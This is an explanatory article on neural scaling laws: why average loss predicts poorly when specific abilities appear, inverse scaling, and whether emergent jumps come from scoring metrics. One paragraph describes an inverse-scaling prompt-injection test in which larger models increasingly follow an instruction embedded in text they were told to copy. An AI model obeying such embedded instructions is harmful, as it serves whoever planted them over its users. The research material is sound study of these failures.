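# Irregular scaling of AI capabilities and the difficulty of predicting when risks appear

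## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave open?

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate an AI model's error to its size and to the amount of data and computation used to train it. Since 2020, developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have used these formulas to decide how large a model to build before paying to train it. The formulas work well for predicting a model's average error in predicting text. They give much less guidance on whether a model of a given size will be able to add numbers, write working software or find a security flaw in someone else's software. On a single task, performance may stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply, or it may even fall as models grow. Patterns like these, which are not smooth enough to extrapolate, are called irregular scaling. Many of the risks that people associate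 with AI depend on specific abilities, so predicting when a risk will appear requires working out what a model's average error implies about a particular ability.

### Parameters, data, compute and loss

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function. In pretraining, the long main training run on a broad collection of text, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and slightly adjusts the parameters to raise that token's probability. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

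Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the still-standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For GPT-3, this comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

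The pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a test text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens in the text and measured in nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^-2, or about one in seven, for the correct token.

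Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell smoothly as model size, data or compute increased, as long as neither of the other two was in short supply. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. The network's proportions, such as its depth and width, had little effect on the loss.

### The standard formula

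Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted more than 400 training runs with the formula that most later work starts from:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because a sentence can continue in several ways, so text is not fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate E at 1.69 nats. A/N^a is the penalty for limited model size, and it shrinks as N grows; they estimate A = 406.4 and a = 0.34. B/D^b is the penalty for limited training data, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. The two penalties together make up the reducible loss, which more resources can lower.

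Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their analysis, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a size penalty of about 0.08 and a data penalty of about 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. Gopher, an earlier model, used similar compute but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Its size penalty is lower, at 0.05, but its data penalty is higher, at 0.25, so its loss is 1.99. The formula was made to help divide a fixed compute budget between size and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula's constants have no deep meaning, since they change with the text and how it is tokenized.

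When a developer divides each budget in the best proportion, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss becomes a power law in compute alone:

L − E = K/C^s

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(L − E) = log K − s·log C, which is a straight line with slope −s. That is why scaling plots have logarithmic axes, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance. If E is not subtracted, the points bend away from the line and level off as the loss approaches its floor.

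Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found such straight lines for images, video and mathematics problems after subtracting a fitted floor. For language, they could not estimate the floor even from the largest models at the time.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.05 for compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.89. A hundredfold increase multiplies it by 0.79 and a thousandfold increase by 0.71. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20).

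The 11% drop in that example assumes that the whole loss is reducible, because Kaplan and colleagues subtracted no floor. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.69 nats, and their constants imply a steeper exponent of about 0.15 for the loss above it. Ten times the compute then multiplies that remainder by 0.70, but for a model like Chinchilla the remainder is only an eighth of the total, so the total loss falls by about 4%. Extrapolating the loss therefore requires an estimate of the floor as well as the exponent.

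### Why the average does not fix the score on a task

A downstream task is a specific job used to test the finished model, such as arithmetic, exam questions or a programming exercise. The score is usually the share of correct answers. Models with a lower loss score higher on average. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every collection of documents in one large test set, and it averaged 67.5% against Gopher's 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects. But scores didn't rise in every subject. Anatomy rose from 56% to 70%, while college mathematics fell from 37% to 32% and econometrics from 43% to 39%. The subject tests are short, so the two declines may be due to chance. Even so, the changes vary widely for two models whose predicted losses differ by less than 3%.

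Scaling laws predict a model's average loss, which can hide a large change in a specific ability. Suppose that one token in a million in the test text is the answer to a three-digit sum, and that a larger model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to nearly zero, taking it from very poor to almost perfect. The average loss falls by only about 0.000005 nats, which is too little to see on a scaling plot. A model that learned nothing about sums but got slightly better at punctuation could have the same average loss.

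*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) centres a policy argument on the contrast between what it calls smooth general capability scaling and abrupt specific capability scaling. Most of the paper's authors were at the AI company Anthropic. General performance improves so regularly that a company can predict how much a bigger training run will improve it, but a specific ability may appear without warning. The paper compares this to climate and weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

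Their best-known example is addition. Every GPT-3 model below 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%. For those last two sizes, with 300 billion tokens each, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives losses of 2.09 and 2.00, a fall of about 4%. The formula's constants come from a different dataset, so this gives only the order of magnitude. Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, where guessing yields 25%. Its versions below 6 billion parameters stayed under 30%, and the full model reached 60%. In a set of Google models that wrote short programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters.

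These are three hand-picked cases, and the measurements are coarse. The GPT-3 series has no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we can't tell from it whether accuracy on addition rose suddenly or steadily. The cases do show that someone with only the smaller models and their losses would have had no good basis for predicting 80%.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed how sudden gains could add up to a smooth curve. They supposed that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, each of which it either has or lacks, and that training adds the most frequently useful pieces first. If how often the pieces are useful follows a power law, so does the total loss. To check that the mechanism can work, they trained simple networks on an artificial problem made of 500 small puzzles, some common and most rare. Each puzzle went from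 unsolved to solved at a fairly definite scale, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

The pattern was less clear in real language. In a family of open models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes, as one would expect if a prediction draws on many pieces of knowledge. So the theory gives no reason to expect every ability to arrive abruptly, but it does show that a smooth fall in total loss is not evidence that each ability improves smoothly.

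Recent experiments have tested the link between loss and score more directly, with mixed results. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models that differ in size and in the method used to stretch a limited supply of data. Loss alone predicted average accuracy across five language tests, with every run falling on a single curve. This is good evidence that loss predicts average scores on tasks where small models already do better than chance.

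*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models in five groups. Models in the same group share a design, size and amount of data per parameter, and differ only in weight decay, the training setting that controls how strongly the parameters are held near zero. After further training on reasoning problems, models with lower pretraining loss usually did better, but three of the five groups included pairs in which the model with lower loss did worse. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which models with identical loss differed in accuracy.

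A plausible reason, given by Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, is that two models can have the same average loss but different spreads of loss across tokens. One may be moderately good on all tokens, while the other is excellent on some and poor on others. The paper describes steady improvement, plateaus and decline on individual tasks, though how common each pattern is remains disputed. Single scores are also noisy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on one task varies considerably between copies of the same model saved at different points in training, especially when the model is small.

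### From a calendar date to a harm

A forecast that some dangerous use of AI will become possible by a given year has to pass, openly or not, through a chain of estimates:

calendar date → training compute → pretraining loss → task score → real-world harm

Uncertainty enters at every link, and an error at one link carries over into the next.

How much compute developers will use by a given date depends on money, chips and electricity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. The review gives two figures for the increase by 2030, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold, which correspond to three and five years of growth at that rate. It also estimates that training methods improve two- to sixfold a year, so the same result needs that much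 less compute a year later. Together, the two trends increase effective compute 10 to 30 times a year. At that pace, a thousandfold gain would take two to three years, if investors keep paying. The review puts the computing cost of a frontier run at about $500 million and projects $1–10 billion for the next generation.

The step from compute to loss is the best understood, but it is still inexact. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in their data, so projections from very small models differ from projections from larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests their formula on runs not used to fit it and finds that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and tested runs widens. The formula also predicts only pretraining loss. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from later training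 and from letting a model work longer on each problem, which pretraining loss does not reflect.

The usual method for predicting task scores fits one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to accuracy. The difficulties with individual tasks all arise in the second step, and in practice they add to the error in the predicted loss. Hu and colleagues tested the second kind of curve using the true loss, to keep the first error out of the comparison. Forecasters can't do this for a model that does not exist yet, because its loss has to be predicted too.

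Finally, test scores do not measure harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions, and some test questions have leaked into the training data, which inflates the results. Harm also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and what safeguards are in place. Test scores may therefore overstate the danger, but they can also understate it, because tests don't cover everything.

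Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this with a task they thought language models clearly should not be used for. They gave models short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend. Larger models were more accurate, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a tool built to score this risk. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS. They caution that the data contain measurement errors. No one had trained the model for this task, and no one had measured its performance on it until Ganguli and colleagues thought to run the test.

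## How often does performance on a single task follow a smooth curve?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that as pretraining loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of 46 standard tests, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, scattered widely, stayed flat or jumped. This count gives some indication of how common irregular scaling is, which hand-picked examples such as GPT-3's results on addition can't, but it covers only small models and depends on judgements about the shapes of curves.

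### Forty-six tasks and six kinds of curve

Lourie and colleagues took all their results for this count from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024). Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues had trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The training text came from three collections, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, and the amount ranged from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. The 46 tasks include reading comprehension, everyday reasoning, law-school admission questions and small symbolic puzzles.

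Gadre and colleagues had proposed a formula linking the loss L to the share of wrong answers:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

The constant ε is the error rate of a very poor model, while k and γ determine how far and how quickly errors fall as the loss improves. For example, if ε = 0.75, k = 4 and γ = 1, a model gets 55% of answers wrong at a loss of 3 nats, 42% at 2.5 nats and 21% at 2 nats. Plotting the error rate against exp(−γL) instead of L turns this curve into a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to a larger model.

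Lourie and colleagues fitted this formula to each task and sorted the tasks into six classes according to what happens to accuracy as the loss falls:

- Predictable: accuracy rises, with little scatter around the trend.
- Inverse: accuracy falls.
- Nonmonotonic: accuracy switches between rising and falling. Their example is CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.
- Noisy: accuracy rises, but individual models land far from the trend.
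- Trendless: accuracy is flat, or the scatter hides any trend. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, looks like this in a second group of models that they examined.
- Breakthrough: accuracy starts flat, rises abruptly and then levels off. GPT-3's results on three-digit addition resemble the first two stages.

These irregularities cause different forecasting problems. On a noisy task, a forecaster can get the direction right and still miss the next model's score by a wide margin. On a nonmonotonic task, the forecaster may get even the direction wrong. A breakthrough task follows an S-shaped curve, and many different S-curves are almost identical along the flat part at the start. If all the models tested so far are on that flat part, a forecaster can learn little from their scores about when the rise will begin or how high it will go.

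### Why an average can be smooth when its parts are not

Gadre and colleagues used the same models to argue that downstream performance is predictable, which was true for the measure they chose, average error over many tasks. They used the usual chain of two curves, with average error in place of the score on one task. Using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute as all the fitted models combined.

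Gadre and colleagues' prediction of the average error over 17 tasks was off by 0.05% of the true value for the model trained on RedPajama, 0.14% for C4, and 2.94% for RefinedWeb. For a smaller model trained on far more text, it was off by 3.6%. A few percent is therefore a fairer summary of how far off the predictions were than 0.05%. They could also use the formula to rank models, and across nine of their larger ones, the predicted and actual orders had a correlation of 0.88.

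Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene, they were off by 26% for RedPajama, 80% for C4 and 82% for RefinedWeb. If a model's true error rate were 40%, an 82% miss would mean predicting an error rate of either 73% or 7%. On three other tasks, predictions were off by 2% to 29%. Gadre and colleagues report this contrast and leave predicting single tasks to future work, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

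A made-up example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose that four models, each larger than the last, take four tests:

| Model | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 40% | 25% | 35% | 60% | 40% |
| Second | 44% | 26% | 58% | 48% | 44% |
| Third | 48% | 58% | 60% | 26% | 48% |
| Largest | 52% | 60% | 61% | 35% | 52% |

The average rises by four points with each larger model, though only task A improves steadily. Scores on tasks B and C jump at different model sizes, and task D gets worse before partly recovering. A forecaster could reasonably project an average of 56% for a fifth model, but would have no basis for predicting its score on task D. Someone with only the two smallest models would also have missed the jump on task B.

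These numbers were chosen to cancel out, but across many tasks chance produces much of the same cancellation. If scores on single tasks typically differ from their trends by 10 points, independently of each other, the average of 17 tasks typically differs from its trend by 10/√17, or about 2.4 points. With 46 tasks, the difference is about 1.5 points. The deviations don't cancel if scores on many tasks jump together, for instance because the tasks all depend on one underlying skill.

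Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tasks because at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 percentage points above chance on each. The choice of tasks mattered little, though it could have made prediction easier. Their error was still below 3% when they averaged all 46 tasks, and the predictions remained fairly stable even when they dropped 40 of them.

The gap in model size mattered more. Removing the 1.4-billion-parameter model raised the error on the RedPajama average from 0.05% to 10.64%. The largest remaining model had 411 million parameters, so the extrapolation in compute grew from about 24-fold to about 280-fold. Even when an average follows a smooth curve, predicting it accurately still takes a fairly large model near the end of the observed range.

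### When larger models do worse

Some tasks show inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse on them than smaller ones, contrary to the usual expectation. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest they ran to find such tasks. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. They also tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to make sure that the results were not specific to one family of models.

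For every winning task, people checked a sample of the questions and agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. This check was necessary because a faulty answer key can produce inverse scaling by itself. If someone swapped "true" and "false" in the key to an easy quiz, better models would get lower marks.

McKenzie and colleagues propose four reasons why larger models do worse on some tasks. One is that a model can repeat memorised text instead of following an instruction. The Memo Trap task asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models have memorised the proverb better and are more likely to finish it with "fonder".

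Another explanation is imitation of human mistakes. One task presents arguments of the form "if Ann has a pet, she has a dog; she has no dog; so she has no pet" and asks whether the conclusion follows. It does, but people often get this kind of argument wrong, and the training text may contain many such errors. In most model families, accuracy fell from near 100% in small models to near 0% in larger ones. The drop was so extreme partly because of the test's design. The right answer was always "yes", so a shift towards answering "no" could make nearly every answer wrong.

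A third proposed cause is that the real task contains an easier one. NeQA inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions, for example asking what a beagle is not a type of. Small models score near chance. Larger models have learned to connect beagles with dogs but still don't account for the "not", so they choose "dog" and score below chance.

Finally, the worked examples in a prompt can mislead the model. In Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was wise. In all the examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the final question a bad bet wins. Larger models tended to judge the bet by its outcome and ignore the odds. McKenzie and colleagues present all four causes as hypotheses, and some tasks could fit more than one.

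If a hidden easier task causes the decline, a still larger model might reverse it by noticing the "not" and answering the real question, producing a U-shaped curve. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 winning tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling, while six had become U-shaped and one improved throughout.

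Wei and colleagues point out that even when performance followed a U-shape, the largest model often did no better than the smallest, and sometimes worse. McKenzie and colleagues report that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on Memo Trap, NeQA and Resisting Correction, a task about copying sentences that contain errors. With only four PaLM models, an upturn could depend on a single data point. The hidden-task explanation fits the pattern, but Wei and colleagues call it speculative and did not test it.

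The direction of a scaling trend also depends partly on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt, the curves for the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat.

Results from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, were just as mixed. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 reached 100%. GPT-4 also did well on the argument about pets, but it scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. A forecaster who extended the downward trend would have been right about Memo Trap but badly wrong about Hindsight Neglect.

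An improving trend can also reverse. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, a model must copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, and one of the sentences contains an instruction. Performance improved up to roughly 10^21 FLOP of training compute and then declined, probably because larger models were better at following instructions, including the one they were supposed to ignore. McKenzie and colleagues measured loss on this task, so some of the decline may reflect growing confidence in wrong answers. Still, a developer who tested only the smaller models would have concluded that scaling was fixing the problem.

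Like training compute, the computation a model does while answering a question can have this effect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as that computation increases.

The contest shows that inverse scaling is real, but it can't show how often it occurs, because the organisers offered money for examples of it. The 46 tasks in Lourie and colleagues' count are better evidence on frequency, because Gadre and colleagues had taken them from a general test suite. A few of those tasks still showed inverse scaling.

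### Changing the measurement changes the curve

Lourie and colleagues also found that the apparent relationship between loss and accuracy can depend on the text used to measure the loss. They compared models trained on C4, which is filtered English web text, with models trained on RedPajama. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better, reaching higher accuracy even at a worse loss.

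On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, RedPajama looked better than C4 when loss was measured on C4 text but worse when loss was measured on code.

Both comparisons used the same models and test scores, and only the horizontal axis differed. C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it has a high loss on code, which moves its point sideways on the chart. This can make C4 look like the more efficient training data, because its models achieve the same accuracy despite a worse loss. The reversal shows that a curve from loss to accuracy fitted on one mixture of training data may give wrong predictions for a model trained on another.

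The type of curve can also change between studies. Lourie and colleagues compared the models from Gadre and colleagues with 200 saved models, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, from a project by Magnusson and colleagues. They measured both groups' loss on C4 text. The two projects shared ten tasks, and Lourie and colleagues highlight three on which the trends differed.

The clearest change was on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean scaling law in the second. But Gadre and colleagues had used a version of the test with fewer answer choices, which raises the score from guessing, and the two projects also used different prompts, worked examples and model designs. The comparison can't show which of these differences caused the change.

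Both projects found that performance on MMLU improved, but the curves differed in shape and scatter. These differences are weaker evidence of unreliability than a change of direction.

BoolQ looked trendless in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend was easier to see over the wider range in the first project. If, hypothetically, accuracy rose by 20 points for each nat of improvement in loss, models whose losses differed by only 0.1 nats would differ in accuracy by about 2 points, which random variation could easily hide. A flat-looking curve may mean that scale has no effect on a task, or that the models are too similar for an effect to show.

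### How much weight the 39% can bear

The first uncertainty is in how the tasks were sorted. Lourie and colleagues defined the six classes informally, because researchers might disagree about formal criteria too. They report how closely the formula fits each task, but no fixed cutoff separates a predictable task from a noisy one, so a stricter or more lenient reader would arrive at a different percentage.

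Forty-six tasks are also a small sample. If they were a random selection from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for the share of predictable tasks would run from about 26% to 54%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the tasks were not chosen at random and some are closely related. HellaSwag, for example, appears twice, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with ten.

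Some irregular curves may come from faulty tests. SIQA, a test of social reasoning, had wrong answer labels in the software version that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments. Lourie and colleagues noticed the error and left SIQA out of their analysis. Other tests may contain undetected errors.

The models' small size is a bigger problem for applying the figure to frontier systems. By the usual formula, the biggest training run in the data took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, and GPT-3 took about 40 times as much in 2020. The smaller models were close to guessing on many of the harder tests. Only 17 of the 46 tasks met the requirement that at least one 154-million-parameter model score 10 points above chance. Performance on a task that shows no trend in these models could improve steadily with more compute.

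A task could meet that criterion and still have an irregular curve. Lourie and colleagues classed CommonsenseQA, one of the 17, as nonmonotonic, so the irregularity can't be due only to weak models.

The 39% figure could also be too optimistic as a guide to forecasting. Tasks were labelled "predictable" based on results already collected, which is an easier standard than predicting a larger model's score in advance. The models had only been pretrained, without the later training that frontier systems get. Most of the tasks were ordinary language tests, and none resembled a long cyberattack or a laboratory project. Since the figure may be too low for some reasons and too high for others, it can't be corrected to give a rate for frontier models.

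Poorly tuned training settings may be another source of irregularity. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines why scaling laws for loss often seem unreliable in small models. It attributes most of this to poor tuning of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. The paper repeats the 39% result but does not reclassify the 46 tasks.

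With only 4 combinations of settings tried at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of random combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

Gadre and colleagues chose their settings by training 435 small models at about 20 tokens per parameter and did not retune for other ratios, so some of their models could have been poorly tuned. But poor tuning may not explain the irregular task curves. Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against each model's measured loss, so a badly tuned model should have both a higher loss and a lower score, and so stay near the curve.

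That argument works only if models with equal loss have equal abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues that this holds when the training data stay the same, even if model size, design and settings vary. If so, better tuning would make the loss easier to predict but leave many of the jumps and reversals in place. Whether some of the jumps come from the way tests are scored is a separate question.

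## Are sudden jumps real, or produced by the scoring?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made the best-known case for sudden jumps, collecting dozens of examples from earlier work. They call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Such an ability follows the breakthrough pattern, and extrapolating from the scores of smaller models would not have predicted it.

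One of their examples is a set of arithmetic problems that includes three-digit addition, the task on which GPT-3 had improved steeply. GPT-3's scores on the set began to rise sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, stayed close to zero until about 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters, so LaMDA needed about five times as much compute to gain the same ability.

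A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), proposed that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They split emergence into two claims: that the change is sharp, and that nobody could have predicted the scale at which it happens. Either can be true without the other. Forecasters can easily plan for a steep rise if they know the scale in advance, but a gentle rise after a long flat stretch can still surprise them.

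### Full marks or nothing

Their argument starts from the loss on a single token. If a model's loss on the correct token is ℓ nats, the probability it gives to that token is exp(−ℓ). Suppose an answer has L tokens and the marker gives credit only when all of them are right. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one token makes a mistake on another no more or less likely, the chance of full marks is

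exp(−ℓ)^L = exp(−L·ℓ)

The same arithmetic applies to any task that needs a series of correct steps. For a task with 32 steps, it gives these results:

| Success on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 3% |
| 95% | 1.6 | 19% |
| 98% | 0.64 | 52% |
| 99% | 0.32 | 72% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% halves the number of mistakes, but the model still almost never finishes the task. Raising it from 90% to 99% takes the model from nearly always failing to succeeding nearly three times in four. Someone who recorded only completed tasks would see a long flat stretch followed by a jump, even though the model had been making fewer mistakes all along.

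The formula also shows why the jump looks steep on a scaling plot. Halving the loss on each step raises the success rate to its square root. A model that succeeds 0.01% of the time would rise to 1% after one halving, then to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. If the loss on these tokens follows a power law with no floor, each halving requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so these points are evenly spaced along the logarithmic compute axis. On a test with 100 questions, the model at 0.01% would probably score zero, which makes the start of the curve look even flatter.

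Longer tasks need more reliable steps. To succeed on half of its attempts, a model needs about 87% success on each step of a five-step task and about 98% on each step of a 32-step task. Under this mechanism, models should succeed at short tasks first, while success rates on long tasks should stay near zero for longer and then rise.

### Marking the same answers twice

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether scoring produces the jumps, using the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, which had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models saw two solved examples, then multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the researchers gave credit only for fully correct answers, performance on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens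 that must be added, deleted or replaced to get the right answer. An answer with one wrong digit scored better than nonsense under this measure, and performance improved smoothly with model size.

They also kept the all-or-nothing scoring but generated many more test questions. The larger test showed that even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

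This is good evidence about the shape of those curves, but it comes from four model sizes, and the 26-fold gap between the two largest could hide a jump. The experiment also didn't include a forecast of the largest model's score from the smaller models' scores, so it shows that progress was gradual in hindsight, which is easier to establish than that it was predictable.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also looked for possible jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. It divided the total change in score across a model family by the typical change between neighbouring sizes. Scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give a ratio of 4, while scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 give a ratio of 40. High ratios appeared under at most 5 of the 39 metrics. In a separate list of jumps labelled by hand, exact string match and multiple-choice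 grade accounted for more than 92% of cases. The first requires every character to be right, and the second gives a mark only if the model ranks the correct option highest.

The 92% is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tests use those two metrics, because most jumps would then appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo partly answer this objection by changing the metric on particular tasks. LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

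Researchers have also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when they had to get several in a row right.

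These experiments show that scoring can produce a jump, and they make it the most likely explanation for the arithmetic examples. They don't show that scoring produces every jump. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer says that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper argues only that some previously claimed emergent abilities are mirages, and it leaves open whether language models can have such abilities.

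Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in 2022 and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance, so they agreed that pass-or-fail scoring can hide progress. But they pointed out that jumps also appear on classification tasks, where the model only chooses an option and errors can't compound over many steps. They also could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

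One of those classification tasks, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might explain the flat results and proposed a different kind of model. But PaLM, which shares GPT-3's basic design, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so more scale was enough without a new design.

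The score on a single multiple-choice question changes abruptly. If there are two options and the probability of the right one rises from 49% to 51%, the score goes from 0 to 1. An average over hundreds of questions should still rise gradually if they switch from wrong to right at different scales. The average jumps only if many questions switch at about the same scale, and the scoring rule alone does not explain why they would.

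### From a probability to a multiple-choice mark

Three of the same researchers returned to multiple-choice tests with a larger team. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) followed individual questions through each stage of scoring. They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (a set of difficult school science questions). The families included Pythia, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and Cerebras-GPT, with seven sizes from 111 million to 13 billion. For several families, they also tested copies saved at different points in training.

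The marking software starts with the log-likelihood of the correct answer. This is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that answer among everything it could have written next, and it equals minus the loss on the answer. The software then goes through three steps:

1. It turns the log-likelihood into an ordinary probability by exponentiating it.
2. It divides that probability by the total probability of all the options offered, so that the options' shares add up to 100%.
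3. It gives a mark of 1 if the correct option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

At each stage, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the correlation between the score on each question and training compute across the models in a family. The correlation is 1 when the score always rises with compute, 0 when there is no relation and −1 when it always falls. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by log-likelihood. The first step, exponentiating, did not change rank correlations because it keeps the models in the same order. After the second step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the final mark reduced the correlations further.

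The other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues checked each combination of benchmark, model family and summary statistic. The link with compute weakened in the expected order in at least 82.4% of cases with one standard measure of correlation, 85.6% with another and 90.4% with a third.

The second step does so much damage because it brings in the wrong answers. An invented question with four options shows how:

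| Model | Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the three wrong options | Right option's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 40% | 1 |
| Medium | 6% | 8%, 1%, 1% | 38% | 0 |
| Large | 30% | 10%, 2%, 2% | 68% | 1 |

The probability of the right option rises with every increase in size. The medium model still gets the question wrong, because one wrong option has become even more probable. Even a perfect forecast of the right option's probability would therefore not be enough to predict the mark, which also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. A right option with 40% is chosen if the other three have 20% each, but not if one of them has 50%.

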